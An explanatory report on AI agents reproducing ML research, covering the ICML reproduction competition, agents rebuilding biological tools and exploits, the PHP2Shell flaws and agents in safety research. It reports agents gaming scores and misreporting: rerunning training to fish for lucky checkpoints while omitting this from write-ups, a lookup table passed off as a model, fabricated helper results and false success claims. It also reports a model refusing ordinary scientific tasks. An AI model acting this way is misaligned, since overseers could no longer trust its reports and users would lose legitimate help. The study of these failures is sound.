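Two of SAI's findings are more specific than a score. One paper claims that its method trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released checkpoint had 6.31% trained, about eight times as much. Anyone can confirm this by counting the parameters, without repeating the training. The released checkpoint may be the wrong one, in which case the release is faulty but the claim isn't disproved. Another paper has a table of reliability scores from a judge model, but its repository contains neither the judge nor a script that could produce the scores.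 The table is therefore unsupported, though not shown to be false. 机器之心 includes no reply from either research team.

### Thousands of attempts at once

The largest effort so far was a public competition run by Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, and the research site AlphaXiv. They invited people to use their coding agents to reproduce papers from ICML 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), the competition ran from 15 July to 2 August and offered $20 of computing credit to the first 750 participants who applied. Each attempt produced a logbook, a public record of the commands, results and conclusions for each claim.

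Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Hugging Face's own account, that 1,221 participants published 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers.

| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| At least one verified claim | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 (12%) |
| At least one falsified or contested claim | 23% |
| Conflicting results from independent teams | 242 (11%) |

An automated judge assigned the verdicts. The organisers checked the winners' logbooks themselves, but the verdicts on most papers depend on one model's assessment of another model's work. Agents also sometimes falsely report success, so the positive verdicts need checking too.

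The 23% is about 510 papers. If they include the 242 papers with conflicting results, another team reached the opposite conclusion for nearly half of the papers with a negative verdict. A recount posted on Hugging Face supports this. It found 405 claims, spread over 240 papers, that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. Other participants had verified 142 of one leading participant's 267 falsified claims.

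These conflicts need not be the judge's mistakes. One concerned a mathematical statement meant to hold for α up to and including 2/3. One participant tested exactly 2/3 in 60 cases and found that the statement failed. Another found that it held at four values between 0.1 and 0.5, and dismissed a miss at 0.66 as slow convergence. The judge marked the claim as falsified in the first logbook and verified in the second, and each verdict fitted the evidence in its logbook. But successes at some values can't prove a statement about a whole range, and a single genuine counterexample is enough to refute it.

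The scoring rules encouraged firm verdicts. A verified claim and a falsified one each earned two points, a small-scale or "toy" test earned one, and an inconclusive test earned none. Rewarding confirmation and refutation equally is sensible because it gives nobody a reason to side with the paper. But participants with unclear results scored higher if they reported a conclusion than if they admitted doubt.

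Abid reports that, after review, people confirmed several problems, including a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function that differed between the theory and the code, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler that makes texts equally long. Some counterexamples appeared only late, so short experiments missed them. Authors confirmed several findings and began corrections, but some of the supposed falsifications were themselves wrong.

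### Why toy tests settle so little

Hugging Face's guide for agents required an attempt even when a paper had no code, data or trained weights. Agents could use a toy test if the real experiment was unavailable or infeasible, provided they labelled it and named the obstacle. They could also replace the paper's underlying model with a similar open one if the model was not part of the contribution, and this did not count as a toy test. A "falsified" verdict can therefore come from testing a different model than the paper's.

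Some toy tests had no bearing on the paper. One logbook covers *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a paper on detecting deception in models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper's first claim is to have built a coding environment in which such training naturally leads to deceptive behaviour. The participant's agent gave Claude Haiku 4.5 five unrelated mathematics problems, and it solved two. With so few problems, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. A thousand problems would give a precise rate, but the test still wouldn't use the environment or measure deception.

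The logbooks on a second and third paper contain the same kind of test, justified by the same paragraph, which calls it a "faithful API-accessible proxy" for claims about better reasoning. All three logbooks label their tests as toy-scale and list no verified claims, so they shouldn't add to the 51% or the 23%. But they show that a paper can count as examined without being tested, so the 49% of papers without a verified claim did not all fail.

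A relevant experiment can mislead too if it is small. Suppose a new method raises accuracy from 70% to 75%, and an agent tests the old and new methods on ten separate questions each. The new method will fail to score higher in about half of such tests. Even with 100 questions each, it will score lower in about one test in five. Small tests can also appear to confirm false claims, as they did when the counterexamples appeared only in longer runs. A small test can refute a claim that something always holds, but a small average difference in such a test is weak evidence either way.

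### What a failed reproduction is evidence of

How much a miss counts against a paper depends on how often the same agent misses results that are correct. If W means that the published result is wrong and M means that the agent misses it, Bayes' rule gives

P(W | M) = P(M | W) P(W) / [P(M | W) P(W) + P(M | not W) P(not W)]

The ReproBridge tests provide values for P(M | not W), because they used only results that people had already reproduced. To show the effect of the agent's reliability, suppose that one published result in ten is wrong and that an agent always misses a wrong result.

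| Agent and materials | Misses on results people had reproduced | Chance that a missed result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with a prepared package | 5.3% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5 with the original code | 10.8% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with the original code | 32.4% | 26% |

Even when the strongest agent has the authors' code, a failure to reproduce a result is about as likely to come from the agent's mistake as from an error in the paper. If two attempts by Opus 5 failed independently, the chance that the paper's result is wrong would rise to about 90%. But attempts by the same model often share a mistake, so a second failure raises the chance by less than this.

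A failed reproduction is therefore good evidence that something is missing or wrong between the original experiment and the agent's. If the agent worked from the paper alone, a vague description of the methods is a likely explanation, as in the social science papers. The failure is evidence against the paper's claim only once the investigator has ruled out the other explanations.

An agent's result can be a few points lower than the published one and still support the paper's claim. The published result can also be wrong even if the agent reproduces it exactly, for example if the paper's code selects checkpoints on the test set.

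Anyone who claims that a paper is wrong should identify the exact statement in dispute and choose a tolerance before the run. They should use the authors' code where it exists, work at the original scale, and first reproduce an undisputed number, such as a baseline, to show that their set-up works. If the full experiment is too expensive, they can report that a smaller one failed, but they can't conclude from it that the original result is false. The strongest cases against a paper identify a cause that others can check in minutes, such as a line of code, a count of trained parameters, or a counterexample.

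Anyone who blames a paper for a failed reproduction has to let others inspect their own run just as closely. Agent research does this poorly. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored eight agent benchmark papers on how fully they describe their evaluations, and the average was 0.38 out of 1. None disclosed what it cost to run the models. The average is rough because one person did the scoring in a single pass. Still, when two published results conflict, readers often can't tell whether the harness, the settings or the grading explains the difference.

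The authors should also have a chance to answer a charge before it is published, because their reply may well supply a missing step, as Edward Raff's record suggests. The wording of the charge should match the evidence. "We could not reproduce this" describes an attempt, "this is wrong" requires a demonstrated cause, and "this is fraud" requires evidence of intent, which a rerun cannot provide. 程 also warns that irreproducibility is far from fraud.

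Peer review of such accusations is slow and small in scale. The ML Reproducibility Challenge (2026), now an official track of the NeurIPS conference, accepted 16 papers for its meeting on 10 December 2026. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), each paper must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. *Position* (2025) argues that machine learning conferences should also add a track for refutations and critiques, because influential papers can mislead later research even after other researchers have publicly contested them. Reviewers at either kind of track could carefully check a few dozen accusations a year, while the ICML competition produced negative verdicts on about 510 papers in 19 days.

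## Whether published attacks and restricted tools spread faster

An agent that can rebuild a classifier from a paper can also try to rebuild an attack, or a tool whose developers keep the code private. Some developers withhold code partly because copying a complex tool has usually taken expert skill and months of work. Agents make copying easier, but programming is only one of the obstacles to misusing published research.

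### Four parts of the delay

Let T be the time between publication and first use:

T = U + R + A + O

U is the time to understand the work, R the time to rebuild it as a program, A the time to adapt it to a particular target, and O the time to obtain the data, computing power and access required. An agent that rebuilds k times faster saves R(1 − 1/k), which is never more than R.

The table uses invented numbers for two cases. In both, rebuilding takes 20 days by hand and one day with an agent.

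| Days spent on | Tool that needs scarce data, by hand | The same, with an agent | Attack that needs only text, by hand | The same, with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rebuilding | 20 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Adapting | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Obtaining data, compute and access | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 41 | 27 | 8 |

The agent saves 19 days in both cases, which cuts the delay by 70% for the attack but by less than a third for the tool. Even if rebuilding were instant, the tool would still be delayed by 40 days.

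The saving can be even smaller if the parts overlap. Someone who writes the program while waiting 25 days for the data needs 40 days in total, with or without an agent. But agents can also help with understanding and adapting, so those steps may take less time too.

Cheaper rebuilding can also lead more people to try. If making a copy takes $20 instead of a month of a specialist's time, far more people can do it, even if the first copy appears no sooner.

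### Rebuilding biological AI tools

Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, tested whether agents can rebuild AI tools for biology and chemistry. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body) and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, published the results in October 2026. They chose three tools, listed here from least to most complex:

- A closed molecular design tool, which they leave unnamed for commercial reasons. Its developers have published a paper but no code or weights. The score is the share of generated molecules that are chemically valid.
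- ProteinMPNN, an open tool from 2022 that proposes a sequence of amino acids for a protein of a given shape. The score is how often it picks the same amino acid as the natural protein.
- RFdiffusion3, an open tool from 2025 that generates protein structures. The test covers only its simplest use, generating the backbone of a single protein. The score is the share of backbones that a designed sequence should fold back into, according to prediction software.

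Each agent had 12 hours on one Nvidia A10, a modest data-centre chip, and no internet access. It received the training data and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper, but none of the original code. It could use any design for the tool and measure its own progress. A separate machine then scored the finished tool on tests the agent couldn't see.

The final figure is the rebuilt tool's score as a percentage of the original's, and it compares their performance on only one function. Muthupandiyan and colleagues ran every combination three times, for 72 attempts. Each cell shows the average with the abstract, then the average with the full paper.

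| Agent's model | Molecular tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.6%, 100.7% | 101.0%, 109.5% | 19.6%, 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.8%, 99.5% | 82.1%, 90.5% | 101.1%, 99.6% (lookup tables) |
| Kimi K3 | 100.7%, 99.2% | 87.1%, 92.0% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 100.5%, 99.9% | 67.9%, 76.7% | 2.1%, 18.2% |

All four agents matched the molecular tool on the scored function. At least 96.9% of the valid molecules were distinct, and at least 80.7% of those were absent from the training data, so the agents didn't succeed by repeating a few safe molecules. But validity is easy to achieve, and a valid molecule may have no useful effect.

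Only Claude Opus 5 matched ProteinMPNN. Its best attempt reached 112.5%, but the agent was tuning its program for this one measure, so the result doesn't mean it built a better tool.

No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to, by submitting a lookup table instead of a model that generates new structures. Between 86% and 98% of its structures were almost identical to known proteins. Claude's two best attempts scored about 60%, but at least 99 of the 100 backbones in each had no beta sheets, which may have made it easier to score well. Beta sheets are a common protein structure, and 98 of the original tool's 100 backbones contained them.

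The time limit may explain part of this failure. When Muthupandiyan and colleagues ran the official RFdiffusion3 training code for 12 hours on the same chip, it scored 0%. They hadn't adjusted the code for such a short run, so the result doesn't show that the task is impossible, but more time might have helped the agents.

An attempt cost $12.73 on average for the molecular tool, $19.22 for ProteinMPNN and $31.24 for RFdiffusion3, including the model and the chip. By comparison, dozens of academics worked on OpenFold, a project to retrain the protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 from scratch. That was a much bigger tool, so the difference in cost isn't all due to agents.

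### What the agents already knew

Giving the agents the full paper helped surprisingly little. On ProteinMPNN, it raised the average score from 84.5% to 92.2%, and all four agents improved. On the molecular tool, it lowered the average by 1.1 points, although scores there were already near the maximum. On RFdiffusion3, scores varied too much between attempts to show an effect.

One possible reason is that the agents remembered the papers. A judge model found clear signs of recalled details in seven of the 72 attempts and possible signs in another 17. ProteinMPNN, the oldest and most widely copied of the three tools, accounted for 17 of these 24 attempts. The agents copied little code directly. The largest average overlap with ProteinMPNN's code was 6.3%, when Claude Opus 5 had only the abstract, and the overlap for RFdiffusion3 never exceeded 0.3%.

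Agents are less likely to have relied on memorised code for the molecular tool, because its developers never released any. The judge flagged only three of the 24 attempts at it. These attempts are therefore the best evidence that agents can copy a tool without its code, but this tool also had the easiest test.

Besides the abstract, the agents had the training data and a way to measure the score, which together reveal a lot about what the tool must do. ReproBAIT therefore measures R with most of O already taken care of.

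For some tools, data is by far the largest cost. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a blog post published by the research organisation GovAI, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 today. The protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion to collect. Those structures are public, so someone copying AlphaFold doesn't have to pay for them. A tool that depends on private data is much harder to copy, however good the agent is at programming.

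### Rebuilding published attacks and software flaws

A 2026 system rebuilt 30 published attacks on chat models in an average of 28 minutes each, with success rates close to those originally reported. Such attacks need little beyond access to a model, so faster rebuilding removes a large part of the delay before others can use them.

Software flaws are another test, because public databases list tens of thousands of them a year. A listing usually gives the affected versions and a short description, but often no working demonstration. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a system of several agents that sets up the vulnerable software, demonstrates the flaw and checks that the demonstration works. In *NICE* (Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues, 2026), an agent turns a public demonstration of a flaw into a test that anyone can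 repeat. In *FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026), agents build a small application around the flawed component instead of installing the original software.

| System | Flaws attempted | Reproduced | Average cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-GENIE | 841 | 428 (51%) | $2.77 |
| NICE | 110 | 60 (54.5%) | $0.73 |
| FORGE | 603 | 409 (67.8%) | $1.50 |

The success rates aren't directly comparable. FORGE counts a success when an agent triggers a flaw, even if the agent can do nothing further with it, and it excludes a difficult class of memory errors. NICE is easier to start because a demonstration already exists.

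Agents differ from human experts more in cost than in success rate. Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier project in which security experts spent more than 3,600 hours on 368 memory flaws in Linux, or almost ten hours per flaw. The experts reproduced 54.9% of the flaws, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Agents have similar success rates, though on a different set of flaws, and cost a few dollars at most.

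Tests of these systems mostly measure understanding and rebuilding, because they run in environments that the agents or researchers control. A real target may have unusual settings, need a password or sit behind other defences. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents on 80 flaws in web software. The agents did reasonably well on simple libraries but consistently failed on complex services with several connected parts. When the login information was incomplete, performance fell by more than a third. Agents have improved a lot since 2025, so the failures on complex services probably don't reflect what current agents can do.

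Like agents that reproduce research, CVE-GENIE had trouble setting up software. Shaikh counted 110 failures from set-up and 198 from time or cost limits. A larger budget might let it reproduce some of those flaws.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

When developers publish a fix, anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Many people fear that attackers will now use AI to turn this information into a working attack before most users install the fix. Two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, became a test case for this fear in October 2026. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that the flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in.

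Defenders had a long head start but were slow to fix the flaw. A PHP developer noticed the first signs of it in 2024, but nobody found a practical way to exploit it at the time, and the security team couldn't agree on a fix. On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an AI-assisted audit, and 12 days later it reported that an attack was possible. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem the same day. The PHP Foundation made the fix its top priority, but the fix didn't come out until 21 October, 71 days after the reports.

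Some attackers started before the fix was released, so they can't have learned of the flaws by studying it. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the fix. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, suggests that these attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. The flaws' identification numbers also began to circulate online on 20 October, the day before the fix.

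After the fix came out, attackers made many attempts, but few successes were confirmed. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports that the company's network of sensors, some of them deliberately vulnerable, had recorded 209,276 attempts and two successes by 28 October. Both successes came on that day, from the same attacker. The security analyst Sanabria mentioned evidence of exploitation on another researcher's decoy servers, but thought none of the publicly available attack code worked.

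Decoys can't show everything that happens on real networks. On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries. A week later, Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, wrote in the headline that the attack "ravages servers". The other evidence, including SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, better fits a limited number of targeted attacks. Whittaker also found no initial wave of mass hacking.

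According to Whittaker, the two main reasons are that the flaws were hard to exploit and that the largest web hosts had received the fix before the public release. In addition, Sanabria says that Calif and another security firm, Trail of Bits, had working attacks but didn't publish them.

The fear was therefore partly justified. A few attackers exploited the flaw before the fix came out, but most of those who tried afterward seem to have failed, at least in the first week. A flaw that was easier to exploit could have been much worse, so this case is weak evidence about future ones.

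The October fix also didn't end the problem. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 19 November that PHP had fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete October fix. Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another flaw that reopened a similar attack path. Each fix gives attackers new information and requires everyone to update again.

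In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asked in December whether the security industry had overreacted. The lack of mass attacks doesn't settle the question, because the alarm probably led many people to update quickly.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same speed to check reported flaws. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the team gives no verdict until a member has read the report and tried to reproduce the flaw. Between July and October the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or not reproducible. AI tools caused part of this workload by making reports easier to produce.

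A packaged demonstration could save the team much of that time. With NICE, a single command builds the vulnerable system, runs the demonstration and checks whether it worked. A developer could rerun the test after writing a fix. Nguyen and colleagues have published an archive of 56 such packages, which teachers can also use for security training.

Agents can also help people detect attacks. FORGE records what happens on the test system during a successful attack and uses the record to write detection rules. In a test on artificial harmless traffic, 93.4% of its network rules raised no false alarms. This figure doesn't show how many real attacks the rules would catch, but a company could use them while it waits to install a fix.

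Shaikh also found that agents triggered about 68% of flaws whether the standard scores rated them as high or low risk. The simplified test applications may hide real differences in difficulty, but a low score is still not a good reason to assume agents can't exploit a flaw.

Safety researchers benefit too, since rebuilt attacks on chat models let them test a new defence against many attacks at once.

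Like attackers, defenders save time on only part of the process. Reproducing a flaw faster helps them confirm it, but does little to speed up agreeing on a fix, distributing it and getting people to install it. In the PHP case, auditors needed 12 days to show that an attack was possible, but the fix took another 71. It had to avoid breaking existing programs or slowing PHP down. Then operators had to find out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and whether it had worked, as described in InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

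### Responses

**Withholding code** does little to delay the copying of a simple tool. Agents matched one function of the closed molecular tool for about $13 per attempt, and withholding most of ProteinMPNN's paper lowered their average score by only 7.7 points. Agents fail more often on ordinary machine learning papers when the code is missing, so withholding it still makes copying somewhat harder, but it makes the work equally harder to check.

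The case for withholding is stronger when the missing piece is very hard to rebuild. Working PHP attacks seem to have been that hard, at least for the first week. A developer could test this before publication by giving an agent the planned paper and seeing how much it can rebuild. If the agent fails, that is only temporary reassurance, because a better model may succeed a few months later.

**Managed access** lets people use a tool only through its developer, who can check their identity and watch for misuse. Righetti and colleagues recommend it for powerful biological tools that could cause harm. These checks protect the original tool, but someone who builds a copy avoids them. ReproBAIT suggests that managed access offers little protection for a tool as simple as the molecular one and more for one like RFdiffusion3, though the second conclusion holds only for a small computing budget.

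Managed access is also of little use once a developer has released the weights, so developers have to decide whether to restrict access before release. Righetti and colleagues say that developers should at least test open models for biosecurity risks before release, but report that fewer than 2.5% of releases have had such tests.

Controlling access to data may be more effective, because better programming can't replace measurements that took years to collect. ReproBAIT doesn't test this directly, since every agent received the data. A useful follow-up would give some agents the data and make others find a substitute.

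Data control works best for new datasets. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no biology background, used Claude Code to repeat a published test of the safeguards on an open biological model in a weekend, for about $760. The original researchers had withheld their dataset, but the agent assembled a similar one from public sources. The replication only partly succeeded because the main improvement wasn't statistically significant on new data. Lukosiute also had training code that the original team didn't have. Righetti and colleagues consider the risk from this model low because other public models already perform better.

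They therefore favour tiered access to new datasets of particular concern, with checks on who uses them and why. They also recommend controls outside the software, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. These controls affect O, so they remain useful even if R falls almost to zero.

**Model refusals** depend on which model someone uses. Claude Fable 5 refused the ReproBAIT tasks, but four other strong models attempted them, and two of those have open weights that their developers can't take back. Claude Code didn't refuse any part of Lukosiute's replication. Much of this work is hard for a safeguard to recognise because it looks like ordinary machine learning.

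Stricter refusals would also affect legitimate research, and Fable 5 already refused some ordinary scientific tasks in PaperBenchX. Righetti and colleagues suggest giving verified users access to sensitive abilities instead of blocking everyone. They also want developers to test whether their models can modify or build biological tools, not just use them. Refusals can slow people who have no alternative to a restricted model, but they can't be the only safeguard while comparable open models are available.

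**Delayed disclosure** has the best supporting evidence, as long as someone uses the delay to fix the problem. It gave the largest web hosts time to install the PHP fix before most attackers knew what to look for. Righetti and colleagues also offered to delay their post by up to 90 days so AI companies could respond.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had restricted access to details of weaknesses that their research had found in cryptography, and that they were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. They had already told the US government about the weaknesses, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

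The PHP case suggests that such secrets may not last long. Calif and OpenAI reported the same problem on the same day, another security company reported it within two weeks, and attackers were trying to exploit it before the fix came out. If several groups have similar models, keeping a finding secret doesn't stop the others from discovering it themselves. The time gained by secrecy is useful only if people replace the vulnerable systems before others discover the problem.

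## What faster implementation does for AI safety research

AI safety researchers try to make models behave as intended and to notice when they don't. Their experiments depend on the same kinds of code as the rest of machine learning, such as training scripts, sets of test prompts and programs that count the results. Agents can therefore help them rebuild attacks, repeat old findings on new models, build the older methods that a new method has to beat, and check results that developers rely on when deciding whether to release a model.

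### Repeating, comparing and checking safety findings

Safety findings go out of date quickly because most are about particular models. Suppose a team in 2024 trained a small classifier on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, and the classifier detected 95% of the model's lies. Developers have probably replaced that model several times since. To find out whether the method still works, someone has to load a newer model, adapt the prompts to its format, choose a layer to read from and retrain the classifier.

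An agent can do this work, but it should first get close to 95% on the original model. If it then gets 60% on the new one, the method probably doesn't carry over. Without that check, the 60% could just as well come from a mistake in the agent's code. The agent can't run this check if the provider has withdrawn the original model, so findings about open-weight models are easier to keep up to date.

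Baselines matter because a new safety method looks good next to a badly implemented old one. Researchers tend to spend more effort on their own method than on its rivals. An agent can give every method the same data and tuning budget, which is tedious to do by hand.

The third use, checking, may be the most valuable. A researcher who rebuilt published interpretability experiments (studies of what happens inside a model) has written that many AI safety papers contain important bugs and poor design decisions, most of which nobody notices. Running a paper's released code usually reproduces the published result, bugs included. Writing the code again makes a researcher think about each choice, so the faults are much easier to see. But this takes a lot of time and earns little credit, and this researcher did it mainly because a software library needed the code anyway.

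That is one person's experience, but it fits the results of AuditOwl, which found a median of seven discrepancies per paper between the text and code of NeurIPS papers. Agents make the rewriting easy, but a researcher who delegates it gives up the close reading that exposed the bugs. Keeping that benefit would require the agent to list every point where its version differs from the original, and someone to read the list.

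### Agents that have extended safety work

In two cases from 2026, agents did more than repeat earlier work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists one of them, Anthropic's Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, in a survey of earlier experiments. Anthropic used agents in parallel to improve a known alignment technique, which trains a stronger model with supervision from a weaker one. This setup stands in for a future problem, in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The agents did better than a limited human comparison. Their results were scored automatically by measuring the stronger model's performance, so they could try many variations and keep the best.

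The other case is the CRUX study, one of Kirgis and colleagues' own experiments. An agent had to find out whether a language model's personality can be divided into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. Such traits affect safety because they influence, for example, how readily a model cheats to earn its reward in training.

The agent planned to show that traits trained into a model carry over to behaviour the model was not trained on. An early test found no such effect, so the agent replicated the negative result on Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and on Llama 3. Later it gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the comparison overturned the main claim of its draft, which a weaker baseline might not have done.

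One side result interested the original researchers. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of harmful or risky answers makes it behave badly in many other situations. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not cause this wider misbehavior. Kirgis and colleagues call the result potentially interesting, but the paper as a whole did badly.

### How much faster a whole project becomes

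Implementation is only part of a research project. Let f be the share of the original time that goes on implementation, and let s be how many times faster an agent does that part. If the project used to take one unit of time, the other work still takes 1 − f and the implementation now takes f/s. The whole project therefore speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

For example, if f = 0.4 and s = 10, the project takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of its original time, so it goes 1.56 times faster. If checking the agent's work adds a tenth of the original time, the total rises to 0.74 and the speed-up falls to 1.35. Even an agent that wrote the code instantly and needed no checking would give a speed-up of only 1 / 0.6, or 1.67.

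Checking the agent's work can also cancel the gain. The agent saves 36% of the original time in this example, so if checking takes longer than that, the researcher would have finished sooner without the agent.

The result depends heavily on the kind of project. All the inputs in this table are invented.

| Project | Share spent on implementation | Speed-up without checking | Speed-up with checking |
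|---|---|---|---|
| Developing a new idea | 20% | 1.22 | 1.09 |
| Mixed project | 40% | 1.56 | 1.35 |
| Repeating a published finding | 80% | 3.57 | 2.63 |

Faster implementation helps most with replicating a finding, because the original paper already provides the question and the experimental design. It helps less when training runs take up much of the schedule, because faster programming doesn't shorten them.

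The formula assumes that researchers do the same work, only faster. They may instead use the saved time to test five models rather than one, or to start a project they would otherwise have skipped. That improves or adds to the research without shortening any single project.

Checking agents' work may take longer than producing it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an extreme case. Agents spent a few weeks producing research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, and the researchers estimate that a full review would take them months.

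 Much of that work was theory, and code is easier to check automatically, but the example shows why checking time belongs in the formula.

### When agents run the whole project

The CRUX study tested what happens when researchers hand all of the work to agents. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and had the papers' own authors grade the results. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have memorised the answers. For the second question, the agents had to develop a method that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data.

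Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw, with six days, $3,000 in model credits, an allowance of computing time and full internet access. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the harness. Nine of the 11 study collaborators who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

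The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped promising ideas after weak tests. The agent studying personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents had an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

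Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. That agent found a more realistic dataset, but it used up its credits in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

In terms of the formula, the agents greatly accelerated implementation but did the remaining work badly. A researcher who chose the data and recognised dead ends could still have benefited from the agents' engineering, but CRUX didn't test that arrangement. The study also covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Several of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disclose this as a possible bias.

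Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test with a clearer measure of success. InnovationEval, from the research organisation Epoch AI, tests whether agents can invent a training technique as good as SDPO, a technique recently published by people that trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and neither had seen the SDPO paper.

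Fable 5's technique gave no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's gave 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded gains from chance, Sol's share fell to 15%.

Both models exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their working notes show they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and Sol left them out.

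The agents in CRUX behaved better. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Helper agents invented or misreported results in five cases, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. The difference may come from the tasks, since InnovationEval gave agents a score to beat and CRUX asked them for a paper. With so few runs, it could also be chance.

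In InnovationEval, even models that had the SDPO paper, or had probably seen it in training, didn't match its published score. Coming up with the idea was therefore not the only obstacle to reproducing the result.

### What 936 agents did well

The strongest evidence that agents can help with checking comes from a much larger experiment by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 936 agents from 35 laboratories spent 12 weeks writing 936 studies and reviewing one another's work. In most of the experiments, agents trained or examined open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters, so other agents could check the results by running code.

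The agents kept a record that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. Other agents recalculated headline results from those files and reproduced every result they tested. In the final week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for about four cents each.

The reviews were much more useful when the reviewer ran code. Reviewers that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because the corrected text acknowledged the limitation. An agent editor then turned 276 criticisms into programs and ran them on the authors' data. In these tests, 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones overturned the study's main conclusion.

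The agents were weaker at finding something new. Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning (teaching a model new tasks without erasing old ones) with 166 papers accepted at major conferences. Ninety per cent of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. A fix beat the best baseline in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies.

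In a blind comparison, two Gemini models rated papers by AI agents higher than papers by humans for rigour and slightly lower for novelty. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, which had a structured process for replication. This suggests that agents are better suited to repeating and checking safety findings than to inventing new methods, at least when they can run the code and follow a fixed procedure.

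### Measurements inside AI companies

If faster implementation sped up research as a whole, AI companies should see it first. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

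These findings are compatible. If implementation is a fifth of the work and checking adds a tenth, an agent that writes code ten times faster speeds up the work as a whole by only 9%. A company could easily miss a change that small among the effects of more computing power and staff.

A month later, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability*, traces the comments to the Financial Times and adds that Kavukcuoglu linked the approach to the lab's stronger competitive position.

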